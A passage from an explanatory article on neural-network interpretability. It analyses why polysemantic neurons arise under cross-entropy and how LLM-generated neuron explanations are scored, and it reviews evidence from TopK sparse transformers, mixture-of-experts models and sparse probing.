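A neuron that fires only on A lets the model predict perfectly a quarter of the time, but leaves three equally likely options the rest of the time. With a neuron that fires on both A and B, the model can always narrow the options to two. The second neuron gives a lower loss, so training favours a polysemantic neuron even though there is no other neuron with which it could form overlapping directions.

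The same reasoning applies to any set of frequencies. Let pᵢ be the probability of feature i, and let q be the probability that the neuron is on, which is the sum of pᵢ over the features that activate it. When the neuron is on, the best prediction gives each of these features' tokens the probability pᵢ/q. When it is off, the best prediction gives each remaining token pᵢ/(1 − q). Taking logarithms and collecting the terms gives

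loss = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ − [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

The first term is the entropy of the features, which measures how uncertain the next token is without the neuron and depends only on the data. The bracket is the entropy of the neuron's state, which is largest, at ln 2, when the neuron is on half the time. Training therefore favours a neuron that splits the probability evenly, however many features that takes.

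A monosemantic neuron can tie for the lowest loss if one feature is common enough. With feature probabilities of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, a neuron that fires only on the common feature splits the probability evenly and has a loss of (1/2) ln 3 = 0.55. Adding one of the rarer features raises the loss to 0.61. But the formula treats on and off alike, so a neuron that fires only on the three rare features also has a loss of 0.55.

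Most features in text appear far less than half the time. In a layer with many neurons, of which at most one is active, the bracket becomes the entropy of which neuron, if any, is active. The loss is lowest when the layer uses its possible states about equally often. Take 512 neurons and 4,096 equally common features, again with one feature per token. If each neuron represents one feature, the other 3,584 features activate no neuron, and the loss is (3,584/4,096) ln 3,584 = 7.16, only slightly better than the ln 4,096 = 8.32 without any neurons. If each neuron represents eight features, the loss is ln 8 = 2.08. The gap would be smaller in a real model, which can often predict the next token without this layer, but the example shows how much higher the loss can be when each neuron represents one feature and the rest are left out.

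### Which features share a neuron

The calculation explains why a neuron would represent several features, but not why those features would be unrelated. In the four-feature example, every pair works equally well. In real text, related features often lead to similar next tokens, so combining them on one neuron gives a lower loss. Suppose the next token after A or B is "red" or "blue" with even odds, and after C or D it is "seven" or "nine". A neuron that fires on A and B gives a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible here, while a neuron that fires on A and C leaves all four tokens equally likely and gives a loss of 1.39. Someone looking at the first neuron would probably say it detects a single, broader feature, "a colour comes next".

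The rest of the network can change which pairing is best, because the residual stream already contains information about the current token and its context. In the original example, where each feature has its own token, suppose the residual stream already shows whether the feature belongs to the pair A and B or the pair C and D.

| Neuron fires on | What remains uncertain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A or B, and C or D | ln 2 = 0.69 |
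| A | C or D | (1/2) ln 2 = 0.35 |
| A and C | nothing | 0 |

The best neuron mixes features from two different pairs, such as A and C, because it supplies the information missing from the residual stream. A neuron that fires on A and B would only repeat what the residual stream already shows. This could explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. The characters in the text already distinguish the two, so the neuron can signal something different in each setting without causing confusion.

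In that case, the layer groups the features, but the network as a whole still distinguishes them. To know whether grouping has destroyed information, one has to examine more than the layer's activations.

### Why squared error is different

The toy networks trained on squared error behave differently. Suppose a network must output 1 for the feature present and 0 for the others. If k features are equally likely, the best output is 1/k for each, and the expected squared error is 1 − 1/k. For four equally common features, a neuron that fires on A alone gives an error of (3/4)(1 − 1/3) = 1/2. A neuron that fires on both A and B gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so training favors neither neuron.

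When features are equally common, the error depends only on how many different states the layer uses. In the example with 512 neurons and 4,096 features, the error is about 0.87 whether each neuron represents one feature or eight. The cross-entropy loss was 7.16 with one feature per neuron and 2.08 with eight.

The difference arises because cross-entropy keeps growing with the number of possibilities, while squared error levels off. For k equally likely tokens, the cross-entropy is ln k and the squared error is 1 − 1/k, which never exceeds 1. Failing to distinguish thousands of features therefore gives a much higher cross-entropy than failing to distinguish ten, but only a slightly higher squared error.

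When one feature is somewhat more common than the others, the two losses can favour opposite solutions. With probabilities of 1/3, 2/9, 2/9 and 2/9, the results are:

| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| the most common feature | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| the most common feature and one other | 0.68 | 0.49 |

This fits Bricken and colleagues' view that, under squared error, monosemantic and polysemantic solutions may have the same loss, and monosemantic ones may be better if some features matter more than others. As evidence of equal loss, they cite Jermyn and colleagues, whose toy networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. But Bricken and colleagues add that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this equality was specific to Jermyn's task. Squared error therefore removes one reason for features to share neurons, but sharing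 may still help.

Bricken and colleagues considered the architectural approach "fundamentally non-viable" because language models train on cross-entropy, so they turned to sparse autoencoders, which train on squared error.

### The example depends on a shortage of neurons

The four-feature example has only one neuron. The next table shows results for a layer with more neurons, still with at most one active at a time.

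| Neurons | Loss with at most one feature per neuron | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With three neurons, the fourth feature can activate no neuron, and with four neurons every feature can have its own. The preference for sharing then reverses, because putting two of the features on the same neuron would raise the loss from 0 to 0.35. Cross-entropy therefore favours polysemantic neurons when there are too few neurons, not in general, and this is also when superposition is useful. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively reached a similar view from their squared-error networks, describing polysemanticity as a way of coping with too few neurons.

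Allowing only one active neuron also makes the shortage of neurons much worse. An ordinary layer can represent ten independent yes-or-no features with ten neurons, but a layer with one active neuron at a time needs a different state for each of the 1,024 combinations. The example avoids this problem by assuming that features never occur together, whereas a token in real text has a language, a topic, a grammatical role and many other properties at once. The Anthropic models may therefore have had far too few neurons for their task, even if ordinary layers of the same width would have had enough.

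The experiments therefore provide little evidence about layers in which a few neurons can be active together. In *Sparse Transformer*, for instance, a language model with very wide layers and eight active neurons in each had largely monosemantic neurons, even though it was trained on next-token prediction. The extra width recovered much of the performance lost to sparsity. It may not require a prohibitive amount of computation, since *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) found that layers choosing eight neurons from a very large pool perform competitively for the same amount of computation.

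Bricken and colleagues could still be right that no language model will be fully monosemantic, because some features are so rare that separating them hardly affects the loss. If two features each occur on one token in a million, and each predicts its own token, giving them separate neurons instead of a shared one lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 × ln 2, or about 0.0000014 nats. If context already distinguishes them, the gain is zero. Training might therefore leave such features on the same neuron even in a layer with spare neurons. This gives much more reason to expect some polysemantic neurons in any layer than to expect most neurons to be polysemantic. A layer in which every common feature had its own neuron would still be very useful for interpretability.

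To test how much the result depends on width, researchers could train models with layers of several widths, each with one active neuron at a time, and measure how many features each neuron responds to. If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, it should fall steadily as the layer gets wider. If it stays the same, features more likely share neurons because of how training began, or because context makes the sharing harmless.

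### From polysemantic to superposed

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but this doesn't imply superposition, because features can share neurons by grouping as well as by overlapping. Researchers often infer superposition directly from the shortage of neurons. For example, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues that when features outnumber neurons, the neurons have to be polysemantic "by responding to a superposition of features".

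*Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the safer claim that superposition implies polysemanticity. The converse is false. Shi and colleagues give misalignment as a counterexample, and the one-neuron example is another. It shows that a polysemantic neuron can be the network's best available solution even without superposition, so evidence that polysemanticity helps performance does not establish superposition.

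However, the experiments do not show that grouping causes most polysemanticity in ordinary models, because the restriction to one active neuron can itself cause grouping. Suppose an ordinary layer has two on/off neurons and four features. It can represent A as (0, 0), B as (1, 0), C as (0, 1) and D as (1, 1), with a loss of 0. The direction for D overlaps with those for B and C, much as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues that stored three features in two neurons. If only one neuron can be active, (1, 1) is unavailable, so D has to share a state with another feature and the loss rises to 0.35. A neuron that is polysemantic through grouping after the change could therefore have been part of an overlapping code before it.

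A modest rise in loss after an intervention that prevents superposition is compatible with heavy use of superposition in the original model. Loss could rise sharply if the network had to discard every feature that did not fit, but it can instead group several features in each neuron. In the example with 4,096 features, representing eight per neuron was far better than representing one and ignoring the rest.

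To distinguish grouping from superposition in an ordinary layer, researchers would have to examine other neurons as well as the polysemantic one. For the neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests, they could collect tokens of both kinds on which it is equally active, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using the activations of the layer's other neurons. If a classifier capable of detecting nonlinear patterns failed, that would suggest grouping. Success would rule out grouping for that pair, but not misalignment, and it wouldn't show that the network uses the distinction. Researchers could test for use by altering the activations that carry the distinction and measuring the effect on the predicted tokens.

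## Wide layers that keep only the largest activations

In May 2023, OpenAI reported that training language models with different activation functions made their neurons easier to explain. To measure this automatically, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron, then scored the description on how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, included a sparse activation function in these experiments. OpenAI's announcement does not give the size of the improvement or its effect on the models' performance.

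Both figures are available for a later, more extreme design. In *Sparse Transformer*, Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina gave each MLP layer 8,192 neurons and set all but the eight largest activations to zero on every token. The neurons scored far higher than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues' conclusion that architectural changes cannot make a language model monosemantic, but the strength of the evidence depends on what the scores measure.

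### How a language model scores a neuron

In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 first reads passages labelled with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week". It then reads other passages without the labels and uses the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

r = Σₜ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σₜ(aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ(sₜ − s̄)²)

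Here aₜ is the neuron's activation on token t, sₜ is GPT-4's guess, and ā and s̄ are their averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 4, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 guesses 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.875, although the explanation did not predict the weaker activation.

About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that matched each explanation, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron fired. They also collected phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether these matched the explanation. On average, 64% of the matching phrases activated the neuron (the precision), and 50% of the activating phrases matched the explanation (the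 recall). The "days of the week" neuron fired on Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on Thursday. The test is strict, since any activation above zero counts as firing, but these explanations were among the top-scoring 0.6%.

The score misses such errors because it uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%.

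A neuron can also score highly without having a single meaning, because an explanation can list two unrelated things and still predict the neuron well. One explanation that scored at least 0.8 was "verbs related to movement or running out of something". The score therefore measures how easily a neuron can be described, which is only loosely related to whether it is monosemantic.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, they gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value for a different year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should have changed. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described. This might mean that the explanations are wrong, or that each concept depends on many neurons, so changing one has little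 effect.

The mixture of passages causes a different problem. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that explanations for 400 of the GPT-2 neurons scored 0.160 on average. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on every token of the five top passages and none elsewhere scored 0.227. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not know which passages were the top ones. But the comparison shows that an explanation can score fairly well by identifying the right passages without predicting which tokens activate the neuron.

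Many researchers now use a simpler test called detection, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The scoring model reads the explanation and decides whether the neuron fires anywhere in each passage. This costs at most a fifth as much as guessing every activation. On 81 features from sparse autoencoders, detection scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for guessing every activation. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, uses a version of detection with ten random passages, two top-activating passages and two drawn in proportion to how strongly they activate the feature.

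SAEBench's detection test uses passages without marked tokens, so it avoids one serious flaw that Chen found in a related test. In that test, the scoring model decides whether the right tokens are marked. Passages that did not activate the feature usually had a different number of marks from those that did, so a rule that only counted marks was right about 97% of the time.

Detection scores are still unreliable for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same sparse autoencoder features repeatedly while varying the text, the sample of passages and the wording of the explanations. The ten highest-scoring features in one random sample of passages overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features varied much less. In one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655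 and 0.688 across four collections of text, including Wikipedia and computer code.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

The MLP layer in the Sparse Transformer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are the layer's two weight matrices. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. If five neurons have activations (3, 0.5, 2, 0, 1) after the ReLU and K is 2, the result is (3, 0, 2, 0, 0). The layer then outputs three times the first column of V_out plus twice the third. Unlike SoLU, TopK removes the weaker activations completely.

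Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Each layer had 256 times M neurons, where the width multiplier M was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. K, the number of activations kept, was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They trained each model on about 4.9 billion tokens from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. All the models used the same random seed and order of stories.

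The researchers' main model used M = 32 and K = 8. They compared it with three dense models, in which K is unlimited, using 100 random neurons from each model. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its strongest examples, then predicted whether the neuron would be active or silent on each of 20 new passages. The neuron was silent on ten of these and active on the other ten, which were sampled in proportion to how strongly they activated it. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives 0.5.

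| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, M = 1 | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, M = 4 (equal loss) | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, M = 32 (equal width) | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, M = 32, K = 8 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

A score of 0.866 would mean that GPT-4o-mini recognised 73% of the active passages if it sorted every silent one correctly. The corresponding figures are 33% for the dense model of equal width and 21% for the dense model of equal loss. The gaps are also far larger than the variation van der Ben and colleagues found between collections of text.

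The equal-loss comparison shows that the neurons became easier to describe without the model getting worse at predicting stories. But those two models differ in both width and sparsity. The equal-width comparison isolates the effect of TopK, because its two models differ only in whether the number of active neurons is limited. TopK raised the score by 0.20. Widening the dense model from M = 4 to M = 32 raised it by only 0.06, and the intervals for those two dense models overlap.

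Width without sparsity was therefore not enough to make every neuron easy to describe, even with 8,192 neurons in the layer of a small model that only has to predict children's stories. These stories may contain more than 8,192 useful features, in which case the dense layer would still rely on superposition. But features that share neurons by accident, or that don't align with individual neurons, would have the same effect.

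The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons from the main model by hand, at strong, medium and weak activations, and found a recognisable concept for every one. One neuron fires on loud noises, one on the word "lesson" when a character has learned one, and another on the verb "throw". These judgements are less reliable than the scores because the researchers knew which model they were inspecting and didn't inspect any dense neurons for comparison.

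There is also some causal evidence, which the GPT-2 explanations lacked. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that produce 95% of this probability when all other MLP neurons are switched off. One of them seems to represent a character's hunger. Forcing its activation to a large negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 16 prompts, the median number of neurons needed was 12, although one prompt did not reach 95% even with 50 neurons.

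These circuits are small partly by design, because at most 40 neurons, eight in each of five layers, can be active on one token. The search therefore starts from at most a few hundred neurons for a short prompt. The researchers did not look for circuits in the dense models, so their results don't show how much smaller TopK made the circuits. Some predictions also had other routes through the model. When the correct next word was "mirror", switching off the circuit's 20 neurons left the word's probability at 63% of its original value.

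### The cost in width

A simple formula describes how the loss depends on width and sparsity:

loss = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · K^−0.015

Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls when the layer gets wider or more neurons can be active. Doubling M lowers the loss by 2.6%, and doubling K lowers it by 1.0%. For M = 8 and K = 64, the formula gives a loss of 1.47 nats. Reducing K to 8 raises the loss to 1.52, and widening the layer to about M = 18 brings it back to 1.47.

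To keep the loss constant, the width M has to change in proportion to K^(−0.015/0.038), or about K^−0.4, where K is the number of active neurons. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, but its example is correct.) Reducing K eightfold, from 64 to 8, therefore requires about 8^0.4 = 2.3 times the width.

The figure of 2.3 is approximate, since using the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives values from 1.9 to 3.0. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss was 1.47. This error is more than half the predicted effect of going from K = 64 to K = 8 at that width. Each combination of M and K has only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the error.

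The comparison with K = 64 also understates the extra width needed to match an ordinary model. The main sparse model needed roughly eight times as many neurons to reach about the same loss as a dense model with M = 4. Although only eight neurons are active, the layer has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest ones, so extra width requires extra computation unless some simpler rule narrows down the choice first.

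Very wide layers also have more dead neurons, which Korznikov and colleagues define as neurons that fire on fewer than one token in a million. With K = 8, about 3.5% of neurons were dead at M = 32 and 23% at M = 64, even though the researchers gave new random weights to neurons that hardly ever fired every 1,000 steps. Adding neurons cannot make up for sparsity indefinitely if a growing share of them never learns anything.

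Extra width recovers the loss, as superposition predicts, but other explanations predict this too. Superposition more specifically predicts that width should help most when few neurons can be active, since such a layer has fewer ways to pack several features into the same neurons. In the formula, however, doubling the width lowers the loss by the same percentage at K = 8 as at K = 64. The researchers chose this form because their table of losses was very close to a product of one factor for width and one for sparsity. The differences are small enough that a modest extra benefit at K = 8 could have gone unnoticed, but the losses don't clearly favor superposition over the view that wider layers are simply better.

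Models with equal loss may also differ in ability. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the vector that passes between layers rather than to the MLP neurons, keeping 64 coordinates in all but the last two layers. With 24 layers, a sparse model with 2,048 coordinates had a perplexity of 11.63, close to the 11.76 of a dense model with 1,024. Doubling the width therefore made up for the sparsity, much as in the TinyStories models. But the sparse model correctly answered only 33% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, compared with 56% for the narrower dense model. It did slightly better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Korznikov and colleagues report only the loss, so it is unclear whether their sparse model has similar weaknesses.

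### Compressing the sparse layer

The main model also allowed an experiment on how polysemantic neurons arise. If ordinary neurons are polysemantic because a narrow layer approximates a wider, sparser one, then compressing the Sparse Transformer's layer into fewer neurons should produce polysemantic neurons. The original neurons serve as a list of known features, which ordinary language models don't provide.

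Korznikov and colleagues used the third of the five MLP layers, which has 8,192 neurons, as a teacher. They trained a student layer with 1,024 neurons and no TopK to reproduce its outputs from the same inputs. The student was trained only to minimise the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, not to predict text. After 50,000 steps, the remaining error was about 8% on a scale where 0 is perfect imitation.

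To find which student neurons corresponded to each teacher neuron, they next averaged every student neuron's activation over the tokens on which the teacher neuron was active, then scaled the averages to add up to 1. For a typical teacher neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total, compared with 819 if it had been spread evenly. They then did the same in reverse and found that about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's total.

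The difference between 20 and 150 mostly follows from the sizes of the layers, though the paper treats it as a sign of superposition. There are eight times as many teacher neurons as student neurons, so each student neuron must have about eight times as many connections on average as each teacher neuron. Both 20 out of 1,024 and 150 out of 8,192 are about 2%. The concentration of the connections is more informative, because it means that the student represents each feature with a small, specific set of neurons.

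The student neurons are clearly polysemantic. The four teacher neurons that contribute most to one student neuron have unrelated functions. One promotes body parts after "own", another promotes verbs after "they", a third promotes "again" or "in" after "together", and the last promotes expressions of time after "upon".

The counts of 20 and 150 probably exaggerate the mixing, because eight teacher neurons are usually active at once. When the researchers average the student's activity over the tokens that activate one teacher neuron, they also include the student's responses to the other seven. If two teacher neurons always fired together, they would appear to use exactly the same student neurons even if the student kept them separate. The same problem affects the paper's finding that features which often occur together share more student neurons than features which rarely do.

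Comparing the weights is more convincing because it doesn't rely only on which neurons fire together. Each neuron has a vector of incoming weights, which determines what activates it, and a vector of outgoing weights, which it adds to the residual stream. For every student neuron, the researchers averaged the teacher neurons' vectors, weighting each by its share in the reverse mapping. The cosine similarity, or overlap in direction, between this average and the student neuron's actual vector was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the mapping. The result was similar for incoming and outgoing weights.

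A cosine of 0.60 means that 36% of the student vector's squared length lies along the predicted mixture. The student's weights therefore reflect the features it combines, but the mixture doesn't account for the other 64%.

This is unusually direct evidence that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. The features came from training on language, whereas experimenters invented those in the toy networks. Most of the features are interpretable before compression, and those combined in each mixed neuron can be listed afterwards. The student also reproduces most of the teacher's output, so it cannot have dropped most of the features.

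Superposition requires that the features can still be read separately, which is less certain. If two teacher neurons have similar outgoing weights, the student could use the same neurons for both with little error, grouping the two features instead of keeping them separate. Researchers could check this by training a classifier for each teacher neuron on the student's activations.

The experiment also doesn't show that polysemantic neurons in ordinary models arise this way. The student had to imitate a layer whose output is always a sum of eight vectors from a list of 8,192, so the researchers built in what the superposition hypothesis assumes. An ordinary model might learn features that don't have this form. It also learns its features and neurons together, and trains on cross-entropy, which can favour different arrangements from squared error.

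Another difficulty is that the student has fewer neurons than the teacher and also has no limit on how many can be active. The dense model with M = 32 had neurons that were hard to describe despite its width, so removing TopK may be enough to mix the features. The missing control is a dense student with 8,192 neurons. Compression would not be the main cause if that student's neurons were also mixtures, but the case for compression would be much stronger if they matched the teacher's neurons one to one.

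### Whether architecture can make neurons monosemantic

The Sparse Transformer was trained with cross-entropy, the loss that Bricken and colleagues blamed for polysemantic neurons, yet most of its neurons are easy to describe. Their argument relied on a layer with too few neurons, and the two designs differ enormously in how many combinations of active neurons they allow. A layer of 8,192 neurons with one active at a time has only 8,192 possible states, ignoring activation strength. With eight active, it has about 5 × 10²⁶, so different properties of a token can each have their own neuron.

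An earlier experiment without extra width had a much smaller effect. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, also trained small models on TinyStories and let only the k most relevant units in each layer contribute to part of the training loss. With k = 2, the average explanation score, measured with OpenAI's correlation method, rose from 0.41 to 0.46. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to 6.66, an increase in loss of 0.15 nats. The small gain fits the view that sparsity works best in wide layers, but it could also be because Ferrao and colleagues removed the restriction after training, so all the neurons could be active when GPT-4o mini described them.

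The main reason for caution about the Sparse Transformer is probably that it was trained on simple stories. They use a small child's vocabulary, and 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for most of what they contain. Web text has many more features so rare that separating them would not affect the loss much. The training procedure would also have kept such features from getting their own neurons, because the researchers reset any neuron that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

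The comparison on web text does not settle this. Takahashi and colleagues found that the coordinates of their sparse models responded to a much narrower range of tokens than those of dense models. But a coordinate that is usually zero will almost automatically respond to fewer tokens, and a neuron that fires only on Korean text and HTTP requests could also have a narrow range. Takahashi and colleagues did not measure how well descriptions predicted the activations.

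The score improves on the SoLU test by including passages that activate a neuron weakly, but these have a low chance of selection. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on 100 tokens about loud noises and at 1 on 500 unrelated tokens. The loud noises make up two thirds of the total activation, so they supply about two thirds of the active passages. If GPT-4o-mini correctly classifies all of these and all the passages that don't activate the neuron, but misses all the unrelated active ones, the score is 0.83. A neuron can therefore score almost as well as the average in the Sparse Transformer when five sixths of its activations have nothing to do with its description.

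The paper's examples suggest that this sometimes happens. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires, at about a tenth of that strength, on ordinary words in sentences about a boy regretting that he threw away a telephone, or a girl who dislikes a flickering light. The "loud noise" in the calculation above is an invented case. Other neurons in the paper look consistent at every activation level. For example, the neuron that detects "made sure" responds to that phrase even when it is barely active.

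TopK may also improve the scores just by deleting weak activations from neurons that are otherwise no more specialised. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary models became easier to describe when they counted only the most active neurons on each token, although sparse autoencoder features still scored much higher. In the Sparse Transformer, the deleted activations have no effect on the output, so the improvement is real. But to find out how much the neurons themselves have changed, researchers would need to score the dense M = 32 model again, counting only its eight largest activations on each token as active.

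Scoring different levels of activation separately would answer the question about weak activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which a person or a language model sees several passages and picks the one that does not belong. The passages can come from any part of a unit's activation range. For the most interpretable sparse autoencoder features, accuracy stayed above 75% even with weak activations, compared with 20% for random guessing.

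Korznikov and colleagues scored only four of their 35 models, but they released all of them, so others can measure how the scores change as width grows from 256 to 16,384 neurons with K fixed at 8. If even the narrowest model's neurons are easy to describe, the limit on active neurons is the main reason, and the extra width mainly offsets the increase in loss that the limit causes.

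## Mixture-of-experts layers

The Sparse Transformer has to compute all 8,192 activations in a layer before it can discard most of them. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids this by dividing its neurons among many small MLPs, called experts, and computing only the few experts that a router picks for each token. Developers use this design to get a better model from the same amount of computation, not to make neurons interpretable. If its neurons are also less polysemantic, as several studies report, then sparsity can make neurons easier to interpret without reducing performance.

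### One wide layer in pieces

The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs:

y = Σⱼ gⱼ · Eⱼ(x)

Here Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j and gⱼ is its weight, which is zero if the router did not select that expert. With four experts, scores of (2, 1, 0, −1) and k = 2, the weights are (0.73, 0.27, 0, 0).

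This is the same computation as one wide MLP layer, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show. Suppose each expert has three neurons, and the two selected experts have activations (2, 0, 1) and (0, 4, 0). Multiplying these by the weights and placing all four experts end to end gives a hidden vector of 12 numbers:

(1.46, 0, 0.73, 0, 1.08, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

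The last six are zero because the layer never ran those experts. Joining the experts' second matrices side by side and applying the result to this vector gives exactly the same output y.

OLMoE, an open language model, has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each of its 16 layers and runs eight experts in each layer per token. Each layer therefore has 65,536 neurons, of which at most 8,192 are active for any token. OLMo-1B, a related dense model (one without a router), also has 16 layers, with 8,192 neurons in each. OLMoE uses as many neurons per token as OLMo-1B but chooses them from a pool eight times larger. It is still far less sparse than a layer that keeps only eight activations, because nearly every neuron in a selected expert affects the output.

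Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that all of the top ten models with published architectures in the rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis used mixtures of experts. The performance gain can be large. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens and found a loss of 2.22 nats for a mixture of experts and 2.45 for a dense model that needed almost as much computation per token. But the mixture of experts also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so its lower loss shows that the benefit of extra neurons can outweigh any harm from sparsity, not that sparsity itself does no harm.

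### Routing in a toy model

In an ordinary layer, a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses computation on every token, even when the feature is absent. With routing, it uses computation only when its expert runs, so there is less benefit to having rare features share neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea by adding experts to Elhage and colleagues' toy model, which stores many features in a few dimensions. Each expert separately compresses and reconstructs the input.

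A dense network with six dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a network with three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Only one expert ran at a time, so features in different experts could not interfere with each other. Features in the same expert still sometimes overlapped.

Chaudhari and colleagues divided the larger networks, which had 100 features and 20 dimensions, into 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented more features per dimension than any of these and had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, as one would expect if superposition is useful. Adding experts narrowed the difference in loss and further reduced the number of features per dimension. This further reduction is uncertain, however, because the measure divides by the number of active experts, which rose from one to five, although the routing weights in the formula already add up to 1. The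 extra division alone could make the networks with more active experts seem to have less superposition.

Elhage and colleagues saw abrupt switches between ignoring a feature, storing it alone and storing it in superposition. In mixture-of-experts models, these switches also became gradual. Routing could in principle eliminate superposition by giving every possible combination of features its own expert, but this would take about 75 million experts if up to five of 100 features can occur together.

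Chaudhari and colleagues call their experts more monosemantic, but they mean only that feature directions overlap less. The hidden vectors have no activation function and therefore no privileged basis, so the experiment cannot show whether features align with neurons.

### Probing with a few neurons

To study neurons in real language models, researchers can label a concept in text and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed k-sparse probing, which lets the probe use only k neurons. If a probe detects French text as well with one neuron as with 64, then at least one neuron tracks French closely. If it needs many neurons, the information is probably spread out. The usual score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's detections that are right)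 with recall R (the share of real cases it detects):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found many individual neurons that almost perfectly distinguished a compound such as "social security" from other phrases containing "social" or "security". On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases.

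Adding up the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly every other combination of words. Each neuron had many other triggers, but few activated all three, much as only car wheels activated both neurons in the example from Black and colleagues. This is better evidence for superposition than polysemantic neurons alone, because it shows that a feature can be recovered from neurons it shares with other features. The evidence would be stronger if later layers were shown to combine the neurons in this way, but Gurnee and colleagues did not show this.

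They also worked out that a layer detecting phrases in superposition should have neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases. The first quarter of the MLP layers fitted this pattern much better than the rest. In middle layers, by contrast, some neurons seemed to respond to a single kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that probes can either overstate or understate superposition. A probe may need several neurons to detect a concept even when those neurons are not in superposition. For example, a model might represent living female footballers with three neurons, one each for living people, women and football. Each neuron has a single meaning, but a probe needs all three.

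A high score with one neuron also doesn't mean that the neuron is monosemantic. The compound-word neurons passed the initial test easily. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they hardly affected the score.

### Expert neurons and dense neurons

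In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used k-sparse probing to compare six dense models with six mixture-of-experts models. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained probes using 1 to 64 neurons on every layer and every expert. They then compared each model's best result.

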